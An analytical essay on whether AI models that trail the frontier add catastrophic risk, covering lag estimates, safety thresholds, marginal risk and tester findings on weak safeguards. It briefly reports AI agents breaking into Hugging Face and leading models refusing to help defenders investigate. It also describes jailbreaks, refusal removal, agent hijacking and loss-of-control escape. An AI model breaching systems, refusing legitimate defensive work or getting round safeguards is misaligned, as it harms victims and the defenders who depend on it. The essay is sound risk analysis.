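# Whether AI Models That Never Lead the Frontier Matter for Catastrophic Risk

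## What a follower model is and what the dispute is about

The most capable AI models come from a few companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A larger group of developers releases models that can do roughly what the best ones could do some months earlier. This group includes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba in China, and Meta and Amazon in the United States. Many of their models may never overtake the best. People who study AI safety disagree about whether such models add to the risk of a catastrophe. The answer affects which developers governments should worry about and how much one careful company can achieve alone.

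The frontier is the highest level of capability that any public model has reached. The leader is the model at the frontier, or its developer. A follower model reaches a given capability some months after the leader and does not overtake it. This delay is called the lag.

A model can lead in one skill and follow in another. Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, ranked first for website code in blind votes by developers, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). But the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 pointed out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that Kimi K3 fell short of GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model then seven months old, on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. Calling a model a "follower" therefore requires specifying the capability, and the dangerous capabilities are the ones that matter for catastrophic risk.

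### Open and closed followers

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send requests to them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download and modify the model. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some of these models need specialised hardware, while others run on a personal device. Open-weight releases disclose less than open-source ones. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of how its training data was put together.

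Most measurements of followers concern open-weight models, but many followers are closed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus and Meta's Muse Spark, both from spring 2026, as available only through their developers' servers. Both scored below OpenAI's best model at the time. Companies also switch between open and closed releases. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes Baidu opening its ERNIE 4.5 model after DeepSeek's success with open weights, while Alibaba leaned towards closed releases and Meta wavered between the two.

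The choice matters because it affects safeguards, the measures a developer uses to prevent or detect misuse. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor customers and ban their accounts. Developers increasingly layer such measures so that one failure does not undo the rest, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Account bans and monitoring work only while the developer runs the model. Webster (2026) observes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that anyone with enough computing power can use downloaded weights however they like, including for cyberattacks.

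### How followers catch up

Followers usually have far less computing power than leaders. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. A developer with less to spend can keep up in three ways. It can copy the leaders' methods, train its model on the outputs of a stronger one (loosely called distillation), or invent more efficient methods, which is the only one of the three that could put it ahead of the leader.

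Copying can be quick even when the leader publishes little. Within months of OpenAI releasing o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several developers produced reasoning models, some using several times less computing power for training. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, within seven months of its release. But even a developer that learns a method on the day of its release must still complete a training run, and the leader keeps advancing in the meantime.

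Distillation is a shortcut in which a follower's developer sends the leader's model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens (fragments of words) are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model, and that MiniMax may have drawn 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distillation.

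Distillation works less well when the model being trained is small. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while a distilled version with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Reasoning also seems to need large amounts of trial-and-error training that copied answers cannot replace. The essay's rough guess is that distillation cuts the computing power a follower needs several-fold, though probably not the full tenfold.

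The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) put more weight on distillation, finding in a joint report that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models rests on capabilities extracted from American ones. The two assessments are closer than they sound, since a several-fold saving is a large share of a tenfold gap. But they suggest different outcomes if leaders stop selling access to their best models, because a follower that depends mostly on distillation would fall back more than one with strong research of its own.

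### Measuring the lag

The calculation is a subtraction. Pick a score on some test, find the date on which a follower first reached it, and take away the date on which the leader first did:

lag at score *x* = (date the follower first reached *x*) − (date the leader first reached *x*)

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a recent example of this lag. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach that level, on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days.

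By 3 December Raschka put Kimi 93 days behind, because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight release. The follower had taken 64 days to arrive, while the 93 days measure how old its level of capability had become. That age grows daily until a better open-weight model is released, and then it drops. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December and 177 days behind two days later.

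Both numbers measure past lags. Someone preparing for a new danger needs a forecast of how long followers will take to reach what the leader can do *now*. On 3 December the leading public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and no open-weight model had come near it. The forecast lag can be much longer than the measured one. In July 2026 scaling01 placed Kimi K3 about five months behind the American frontier, but projected that Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted-access Anthropic model, about 11 months after its April announcement, with a range of roughly 9 to 14 months.

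For capability in general, the most careful estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number per model. The index rests on a simple statistical model. Each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope *S*, each AI model *m* has a capability *C*, and the predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−S_b (C_m − D_b)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A benchmark with a steep slope sharply separates models of similar ability. Fitting all known scores at once places models on one scale even when they have not all been tested on the same benchmarks.

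In October 2025 Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months since January 2023 (3.5 before rounding, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3). In May 2026 it put the average for the year so far at four months. The difference is weak evidence that the gap had widened, because four months lies well inside the earlier interval and the method had changed. The first study averaged the lag over levels of capability. The second took the best open-weight model on each day and measured how long ago the frontier had reached that model's level, so its average also included the lag that builds up between open-weight releases.

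The measured lag depends on what counts as catching up. The May study counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older leader unless the leader was significantly better, given the statistical noise. Under a stricter rule, which required the follower's estimated score to be higher, the lag grew from four months to six.

### Why the figure varies with the test

The choice of test can change the estimated lag by more than that. scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 trailed by 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and by 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary estimate of its Epoch score. The Artificial Analysis index gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, where Kimi is strong.

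Predicting when the gap will close is even harder. In *Prediction*, Dborin discussed the gap on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and predicted that a frontier open model would come out on 3 December 2026. On that day, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind by Raschka's measure, which uses a different Artificial Analysis index.

Developers also pick tests on which their models do well. DeepSeek's report on its V4 model showed it roughly level with the American frontier. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, chose its benchmarks before seeing any results and found V4 behind on several that DeepSeek had left out. It estimated an overall lag of about eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers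 tune them harder for the public ones, and Epoch AI warns that its estimate of a four-month lag may be too low for this reason.

The lag varies by skill. Mozilla estimated 4.4 months for the length of task that a model can complete, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives six to seven months for cyberattack skills. A general lag of three or four months is a fair starting point, but a poor substitute for measuring the capability in question.

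The measured lag also depends on which models are grouped together. Chinese models, open and closed together, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and Epoch AI found that the gap ranged from four to 14 months. The average lag for open-weight models is shorter, partly because that group includes American releases. In the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model on Epoch's index for a few weeks.

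All these figures use public release dates, but developers have working models before they release them. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, although scaling01 cautions that it may not have been the version announced. Followers also delay release, so the public lag is off by the difference between the two delays. If leaders test for longer than followers do, or keep their strongest models to themselves, the true lag is longer than the public one. The release date is the right one for misuse by criminals with no inside access, but a model could escape its developer's control before release, so that danger calls for the earlier, internal date.

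### Two kinds of catastrophe

According to IISD's summary, the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on jobs. The dispute about follower models is mainly about two of these risks.

Misuse requires a person who intends harm. The model contributes uplift, which is an increase in that person's chance of completing a harmful task, such as breaking into a power company's network or growing a pathogen. The risk depends partly on how many people have access to the model and whether its safeguards hold against a user determined to get round them.

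In a loss of control, an AI system pursues aims that its operators did not intend, in ways they cannot stop. This can happen without anyone meaning harm. Inside Privacy notes that the report classes it as a malfunction rather than misuse. The danger depends on whether the system has such aims and whether it is capable enough to defeat the people, and perhaps the other AI systems, that try to stop it. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens does little to prevent this.

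A follower might therefore matter a great deal for one kind of catastrophe but hardly at all for the other. The two kinds can overlap, since someone could deliberately release a system with instructions to spread and resist shutdown.

### The two positions

Both sides accept that followers trail by months. They disagree about whether a capability is still dangerous when it arrives for the second time.

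On the threshold view, a model's danger depends on what it can do, regardless of its rank. The danger threshold is the level of capability at which a model gives serious help towards catastrophic harm or could cause it unaided. The leader crosses that threshold first, and a follower with a four-month lag crosses it four months later. The follower can then help a would-be poisoner just as much as it could if no better model existed. It may also have weaker safeguards, and if its weights are public, nobody can recall them. The leader's precautions cover only its own models, and everyone else has the length of the lag to prepare.

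On the leader view, the worst risks come from capabilities that nobody has faced before, and the leader reaches those first. By the time a follower reaches them, defenders have had months to work with a better model. If a follower escaped human control, people could use stronger systems against it, which they could not do against an escaped leader. The leading developer may also widen its lead, because it can use more and better AI systems for its own research. Its decisions would then determine how the most dangerous period goes, whatever the followers did. scaling01 gives a similar reason for measuring the gap between America and China, which is that the gap changes who controls the future.

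## Why a fixed danger threshold turns a lag into a delay

The threshold view rests on four premises:

1. Above some level of capability, a model gives a person enough help to cause a catastrophe that was previously beyond that person.
2. That level depends on the task, such as growing a pathogen, and stays where it is when someone builds a better model.
3. Followers reach each level that the leader reaches, some months later.
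4. Some people who would misuse such a model cannot get past the leader's safeguards but can get past a follower's.

If all four hold, the leader's safeguards block these people from getting help, but only until a follower reaches the danger threshold. A longer lag delays that help without making it less useful.

Premise 3 is an extrapolation from the record so far. It would be false if the leader's progress came to depend on something that followers could neither copy nor afford. People who hold the leader view mainly dispute premise 2, because defenders with a better model might make an older one less dangerous.

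With a small change, the argument also covers loss of control. A careful leader might decide never to deploy a model it could not control. But Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that training keeps getting cheaper, so more and more developers would be able to build one, and one of them might be less careful.

Nick Bostrom gave a general form of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have done good, or a mixture of good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that draws it. For example, Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from common materials. Governments cannot watch everyone, and among billions of people a few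 would want to use such a bomb. Cities would be destroyed even if the discoverers had behaved responsibly, and owning a bigger bomb would not make a government safer. The thought experiment does not show whether any AI capability is this easy to obtain and this hard to defend against.

### How developers define the threshold

Leading developers include thresholds of this kind in their safety frameworks, which list the capabilities they test for and the safeguards each one requires. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, has a threshold for AI systems that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to produce and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. A higher threshold covers novel weapons. A model crosses it if a team with, for example, millions of dollars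 and some recent PhDs could use the model to do what would otherwise take one of the world's few leading specialists. Anthropic says in a footnote that "otherwise" could mean, for example, in a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) works in much the same way. It defines thresholds by what a model might do, or help someone do, that would meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm, meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat beyond what they would get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. OpenAI's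 later *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly counts lowering the barriers to entry for cyberattackers as a systemic risk.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept using the framework's thresholds in the meantime. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI judged that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems without human direction.

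The 2021 and 2023 baselines don't change when a competitor releases a model, so by these definitions a follower is as dangerous as the leader was at the same level. If open-weight models stayed six to seven months behind on cyberattack skills, the lag Epoch AI estimates, one would match Astra in about March 2027, and OpenAI's description of a Critical model would fit it equally well. OpenAI's general description of Critical capabilities may not cover a follower, because it refers to a new kind of threat with "no ready precedent", and the leader would already have set one. But the specific thresholds for biology and cybersecurity contain no such condition.

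Two of Anthropic's four thresholds fit the leader view better. One concerns sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, so the same weights could meet it inside a major AI company but not on a hobbyist's computer. The other concerns automated research, and a model can meet it by doubling the pace of AI progress. A model that repeats what the leader could do months earlier is unlikely to do that, but it could still qualify by replacing its developer's whole research staff.

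### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total risk a model poses, whatever other models exist. Marginal risk is the risk it adds to a stated baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) explains that several baselines are in use. A developer can compare a new model with human performance, the state of the world at some past date, its own previous model or a competitor's model. Marginal risk is easier to measure than absolute risk because catastrophes are too rare to give a reliable estimate of the total.

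The choice of baseline can determine in advance whether a follower model appears to add risk. A follower that can guide a novice through making a pathogen adds as much risk as the leader did when compared with the tools of 2021, but it may appear to add almost none when compared with the models already on sale.

According to Williams and colleagues, Meta's framework of February 2025 set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario, and counted a model as critical only if the scenario would not occur without that model. Read literally, this test exempts nearly every follower, because a more capable model already exists. On a more demanding reading, the test would depend on what is available to people whom the leader's safeguards turn away. For them, a follower without safeguards might be the only model that helps. Williams and colleagues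 found it unclear how Meta applied the test in practice.

Another model can add risk even when an equally capable and equally unguarded one is already available. Williams and colleagues note that some harms grow with the number of users, and that a person might combine two models with slightly different skills to do more harm than either would allow alone. They also warn that if every developer compares its model only with its competitors', small increases in risk can add up unnoticed.

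Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to keeping the absolute risk of its own models acceptable regardless of what other companies did. Since February 2026 it has argued that the combined risk from all developers is what matters to society, and that if a careful company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This position is close to premise 4 of the threshold argument.

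### Why capabilities spread while leaders stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues offer a simple model of why followers keep arriving. A developer spends some amount of money on computing. Hardware converts the money into calculations, and algorithms convert the calculations into performance:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h gives the number of calculations the investment buys, and f_a gives the performance those calculations yield. Both improve with time. Between 2006 and 2021, the number of calculations a dollar bought on AI chips doubled roughly every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved, every nine months, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance at image recognition. Training a program to label photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

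Such improvement reduces the money needed to reach a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also increases the performance that a given amount of money buys, which they call the performance effect.

One illustration uses a large investor, a smaller company and an individual, each spending a constant amount on training. The large investor is the first to train a model with some dangerous capability X. As efficiency improves, the company becomes able to do the same, and eventually the individual does too. Heim and Pilz's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* adds a more dangerous capability, Y, which the large investor has already reached by the time the company reaches X.

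Both sides of the dispute can use this model. Someone who thinks X is enough for a catastrophe will stress the access effect, since X eventually reaches everyone even if the leader restricts access to its own model. The performance effect matters more to someone worried about Y, because the leader reaches Y first and has better tools when others get X. Heim and Pilz accept both points. They want especially strong oversight of the leading companies, and they want governments to use the "critical period" between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to prepare for its arrival elsewhere.

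The model assumes constant spending and equal access to new methods. In practice, leaders have raised their spending faster than others and keep many discoveries secret, which widens the gap. The model also assumes that developers have only the capabilities they train themselves. But when a leader publishes its weights, everyone else can get the leader's capabilities without paying for training.

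The leader's advantage may also shrink by itself. Software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget buys almost no improvement and smaller developers catch up. *AI* (2026), a brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes work by Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson that applies this idea to language models. They compared a developer whose training budget grew 3.6-fold every year with one that always spent $1,000. In their calculations, the gap in prediction error widened at first and then narrowed, because each extra dollar bought less improvement.

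It is uncertain how much this matters for catastrophic risk. Models with similar prediction error could still differ greatly in some dangerous skill. The researchers are unsure that the result would hold for models trained on synthetic data, and they note that a small difference in performance can have a large effect in contests between opponents.

Falling costs also weaken legal thresholds. Developers' safety frameworks have served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. But lawmakers also wanted something easier to measure than danger, and they chose the number of calculations used in training. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations (ten trillion trillion), a level GPT-4 was the first to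 pass. SB 53, as signed in 2025, sets its threshold for frontier models at 10^26.

Such a threshold is a fixed number of calculations, but the capability that developers can get from that number keeps rising. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy cites an estimate that progress in language-model algorithms doubles the effective value of computing about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that first took ten times the legal limit would take less than the limit after a little over two years, and distillation could shorten that time.

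### What it costs to run a follower

A person who downloads a follower's weights pays nothing for its training. They pay only to run it, and that cost has also fallen quickly. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, the kind sold for gaming computers, match the frontier's performance within a year.

That finding concerns general performance, and a small model may trail by longer on a particular dangerous skill, just as the smaller distilled versions of R1 did much worse than the original on graduate-level science. But moving to home hardware removes one more point of control. Someone who wants to run a large open-weight model usually has to rent data-centre chips, and Pilz and colleagues suggest that the companies renting them out could check customers' identities, watch for suspicious activity and shut down models that are causing harm.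 These measures would be hard to apply to a computer in a private house.

Large followers are not very expensive to run either. Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model for cyberattacks, could produce working attacks on the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. At that price, a lack of money is more likely to limit how many attacks a criminal can try than to prevent the first one.

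### A worked example

An invented example shows what a delay is worth if the threshold is fixed. Suppose that 100 people want to carry out a catastrophic attack, and that each has a 1% chance of succeeding in any year in which a capable model helps, and no chance otherwise. The leader's safeguards stop 95 of them from getting help. With no follower, the expected number of attacks over three years is

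100 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 3 = 0.15

Now suppose that a follower with the same capability and no safeguards arrives after six months. For those six months only five people get help, and for the remaining two and a half years all 100 do:

(100 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.5) + (100 × 0.01 × 2.5) ≈ 2.5

If the follower arrives after twelve months instead, the expected total is about 2.05, so the extra six months prevent roughly half an attack. Over ten years, they would still prevent only about half an attack, out of an expected total of more than nine, because the delay postpones the risk without stopping it from accumulating.

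The expected total falls much further if defenders use the time. If by month six they have built defences that block 80% of attacks, the total with the early follower drops from 2.5 to about 0.5. Safeguards on the follower that stopped half of the attackers would reduce the total from 2.5 to about 1.3, even without new defences.

The example also shows that a model's marginal risk depends on the baseline, meaning which other models are already available. Suppose a second unguarded follower appears in month eight. Its marginal risk is zero if the first follower already exists, but it would add about 2.2 attacks if only the leader were available. Each follower's developer can truthfully say that stopping its own release would achieve nothing while the other follower remains available.

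The 100 attackers and the 1% are guesses, and both figures could be far lower. If a helped attacker's chance were 0.01%, every total would be a hundred times smaller. The early follower would still multiply the leader's risk by about 17, because that ratio depends only on the strength of the safeguards, the lag and the period considered. A sceptic can therefore accept the argument and still think the total danger is small.

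### When a lag does protect

In the example, a helped attacker has the same chance of success in the third year as in the first. For some dangers that is probably wrong. Attackers and defenders may both use AI, and the outcome may depend on whose is better. Risk can then take either of two forms:

- In the fixed-threshold form, the attacker's chance of success depends only on whether the attacker's model is above the danger threshold.
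- In the gap-dependent form, the chance falls as the defender's model pulls ahead of the attacker's.

We can compare them by adding one more invented number to those already given. Suppose an attacker has a 1% yearly chance when both sides have equally good models, and this chance halves for every three months the attacker's model trails the defender's. Defenders always use the leader's latest model. The five people who can get past the leader's safeguards use it too, so they keep their 1% chance. The other 95 have to use the follower's model, so their yearly chance is 0.25% with a six-month lag and about 0.06% with a twelve-month lag.

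| Expected attacks over three years (invented figures) | Fixed threshold | Gap-dependent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader alone | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Unguarded follower after six months | 2.5 | 0.74 |
| Unguarded follower after twelve months | 2.05 | 0.27 |

Doubling the lag cuts the risk that the follower adds by a fifth if the danger threshold is fixed, and by four-fifths if the risk depends on the gap between the follower and the frontier. In the second case, the protection also lasts, because as long as followers stay six months behind, their users face the same disadvantage in the tenth year as in the first.

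This protection depends on the gap in capability, which a lag in months measures only loosely. Two models six months apart differ more when progress is fast than when it is slow, and near a performance ceiling they may hardly differ at all. Defenders must also have the better model and be using it. A hospital that last updated its security a year ago has year-old defences, however good the leader's newest model is.

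### Which form fits a given danger

An experiment could help distinguish the two forms. Researchers would keep the attackers' model the same, give the defenders progressively better models, and record how often the attacks succeeded. A falling success rate would point to the gap-dependent form, while a nearly constant rate would mean the threshold was fixed for practical purposes. Records of real misuse could provide a rougher test. If criminals with a year-old model succeed as often as they did when it was new, progress at the frontier has not protected their victims.

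Pilz and colleagues expect the value of a lead to vary by field. Security tools built on an advanced model could find software flaws before weaker models exploit them, so a lead should help a lot there. It may help less in biology, because even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a somewhat weaker model. They also cite a 2019 review by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe of how the balance between attack and defence shifts as both sides invest more. The results varied widely across military cases, and missiles were among the technologies that probably favour the attacker.

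One field can contain both forms. GLM-5.3 produced Firefox attacks for Epoch AI by starting from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. A better model might have found those flaws earlier, before anyone could exploit them. Once the fixes were public, a user's safety depended on how soon the update arrived.

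## Weaker safeguards on follower models

The fourth premise of the threshold argument is that some people who cannot get past the leader's safeguards can get past a follower's. In the invented example, the leader's safeguards stopped 95 of 100 attackers and the follower had no safeguards. Real followers usually have some, and determined users sometimes defeat the leader's. The premise therefore depends on how much weaker the follower's safeguards are and whether attackers exploit the difference.

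### What survives the release of weights

The developer of a closed model can train it to refuse harmful requests, filter content, monitor use, ban accounts, verify customers' identities and keep logs for later investigation. If someone gets around these safeguards, the developer can fix the weakness or withdraw the model.

Refusals are the only safeguard that is part of a model's weights. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) notes that people who have the weights can often reverse refusal training easily.

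| Safeguard | Closed model | Downloaded weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained refusals | Work unless a user finds a way round them | Present at first, but removable |
| Filters | Developer applies them to every request | Work only if whoever runs the model adds them |
| Monitoring and logs | Developer can spot misuse or investigate it later | Developer has no record of use |
| Bans and identity checks | Developer decides who has access | No account to ban |
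| Repairs | Reach every user at once | Old copies keep the weakness |
| Withdrawal | Developer can switch the model off | Copies stay in use |

Many people use open-weight models through an online service, and whoever runs that service can still filter and log requests and responses. The French company Mistral has released a small filtering model called Shieldstral, which screens text and images against rules written in plain language, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Such tools help a company that wants to stop its customers misusing a model, but someone who runs the model themselves can leave them out.

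A licence can forbid harmful uses, but enforcing it is hard. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites an allegation that Meta's models served Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in their licence. It also points out that users can accidentally weaken a model's refusals when they train it further for a harmless purpose.

A closed follower model has none of these problems. Its developer could use every safeguard the leader has, so any weakness in its safeguards comes from the developer's budget, skill or priorities.

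### What testers found

The American centre CAISI downloaded the model's weights and ran them on its own servers for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026). The test therefore covered the refusals trained into GLM-5.2 but not any filters on Z.ai's own service. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with the companies' filters on. This unequal comparison matches the choice an attacker faces, because an attacker can get GLM-5.2 without filters but can't get the American models that way.

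CAISI first sent each model 30 requests for help with cyberattacks. Each request stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, because much security work is legitimate and a model could reasonably help with it. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse, and kept the one that worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

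The results were very different when CAISI gave GLM-5.2 work to do. In ten tasks from the ExploitBench benchmark, the model received a flawed version of the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, together with the fix, and had to build the most powerful attack it could. It had up to 300 turns per task and never refused. Security teams do this kind of work too, and nothing in the task indicates a crime, so an attacker who knows this can leave out the purpose.

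In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. CAISI scored whether a model answered and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result is evidence about safeguards and provides little evidence about how useful the answers would be to a poisoner. All these figures are a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because CAISI used only prompts and did not test copies with the refusals removed.

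The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave it in offensive hacking or in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. The harsher result for GLM-5.2 is consistent with CAISI's findings if SaferAI's tasks, like those in ExploitBench, included no stated malicious purpose.

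Frequent refusals hinder defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, the American models declined to help investigate the breach and Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. A follower with weaker safeguards is more useful to criminals because it refuses fewer requests, and it can be more useful to some honest people for the same reason.

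GLM-5.2 did better at resisting agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document to turn the model against its own user. None of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded in CAISI's final test, and the model held out longer against attacks tailored to it than other open-weight models did, though not as long as the American ones. Users have good reason to keep this protection because it serves them, but a malicious user has good reason to remove refusals, which protect other people.

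Testers have found similar weaknesses in other followers. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July, did not prevent attempts at cyber exploitation. The testers also found that the model helped "without pushback", as Callahan (2026) reported in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback.'* The two institutes published their assessment on 23 July, while Moonshot was still preparing to release the weights, so the safeguards were weak before users had any chance to remove them.

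*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that simple techniques for getting round the safeguards of Z.ai's next model worked between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the techniques, so the exact size of the gap should be treated with some caution. But the UK government's testers at AISI also found that safeguards hardly impeded their tests of recent open-weight models, although DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused.

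### Whether distillation removes safeguards

Anthropic argues that models distilled from its own without permission are unlikely to keep its safeguards. This is true of most safeguards because the filters, logs and bans run on Anthropic's servers, and a developer that trains a model on Claude's answers does not get them.

Whether a distilled model learns to refuse dangerous requests depends on which answers its developer collects from the original model. If the developer asks only about programming, the answers will contain few refusals, and the new model can learn to program without learning to refuse. A developer that also asked dangerous questions and kept the refusals could train the new model to refuse as well.

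GLM-5.2 is a possible test case. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that it may be an illegal distillation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If Graphistry is right, a distilled model still refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests, whether it learned to refuse them from the American models or from Z.ai's own training. The refusals of an open-weight model built without distillation would be just as easy to remove. Distillation may let a developer produce a follower model sooner, but the model's protection against misuse depends on the developer's decisions about safeguards and publishing the weights.

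Anthropic also has a commercial reason to make this argument. Axios reported that GLM-5.2 rivalled Opus 4.8 on agent tasks and cost roughly half as much to run. Restrictions on distillation would slow down such competitors. The Next Web notes that Anthropic once objected to open-weight models mainly as theft of intellectual property and now names safety as its main worry. Anthropic may hold this view sincerely, but its commercial interest is a reason to rely more on CAISI's and SaferAI's results than on Anthropic's.

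The White House has made a different complaint, writing in an April 2026 memorandum that models distilled without permission "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer consistently true, and gave the cyber skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1 as an example. The two complaints are in tension, because missing safeguards matter less when a distilled model is less capable.

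### Monitoring as a deterrent

Shortly after GLM-5.2 came out, Joshua Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that refusals had never been what mainly held attackers back. A patient attacker could get help from a leading closed model by opening fake accounts and wording requests cleverly. But the company running the model logged everything, so if it later discovered the attacker, defenders could learn the attacker's methods, goals and targets from its records. Saxe thought this risk seemed to have been enough to limit attackers' use of AI agents over the preceding nine months.

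GLM-5.2 removed that risk. According to Saxe, a criminal could run it privately on eight data-centre chips and train it to agree to any request, and black-market services would soon rent out such models to other criminals. Saxe considered GLM-5.2 more dangerous than the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, because Mythos ran on private servers where staff watched for misuse around the clock.

A simple calculation shows when that would be right. Suppose an attacker values each model as

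value = (chance of success × gain) − (chance of exposure × loss)

and that the attack would bring a gain of 100, while exposure would cost 60. These figures are invented. With the leader's model the attack has a 30% chance of success and a 25% chance of exposure, so its value is 30 − 15 = 15. An unmonitored follower gives only a 20% chance of success, but adds no risk of exposure, so its value is 20. The attacker chooses the weaker model.

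The order reverses if the chance of exposure with the leader's model falls below one in six, or if the attacker has little to lose, such as a spy agency that no court can reach. Saxe's argument is therefore strongest for criminals who fear arrest, and it depends on them believing that the monitoring works.

Saxe's recommendation is less common among people worried about followers. Since attackers will have capable models anyway, Saxe wants far more defenders to have access to the strongest closed models, even if some attackers get access too. Saxe accepts the threshold view's account of the danger and relies on the leader's models to counter it.

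### Misuse of closed models

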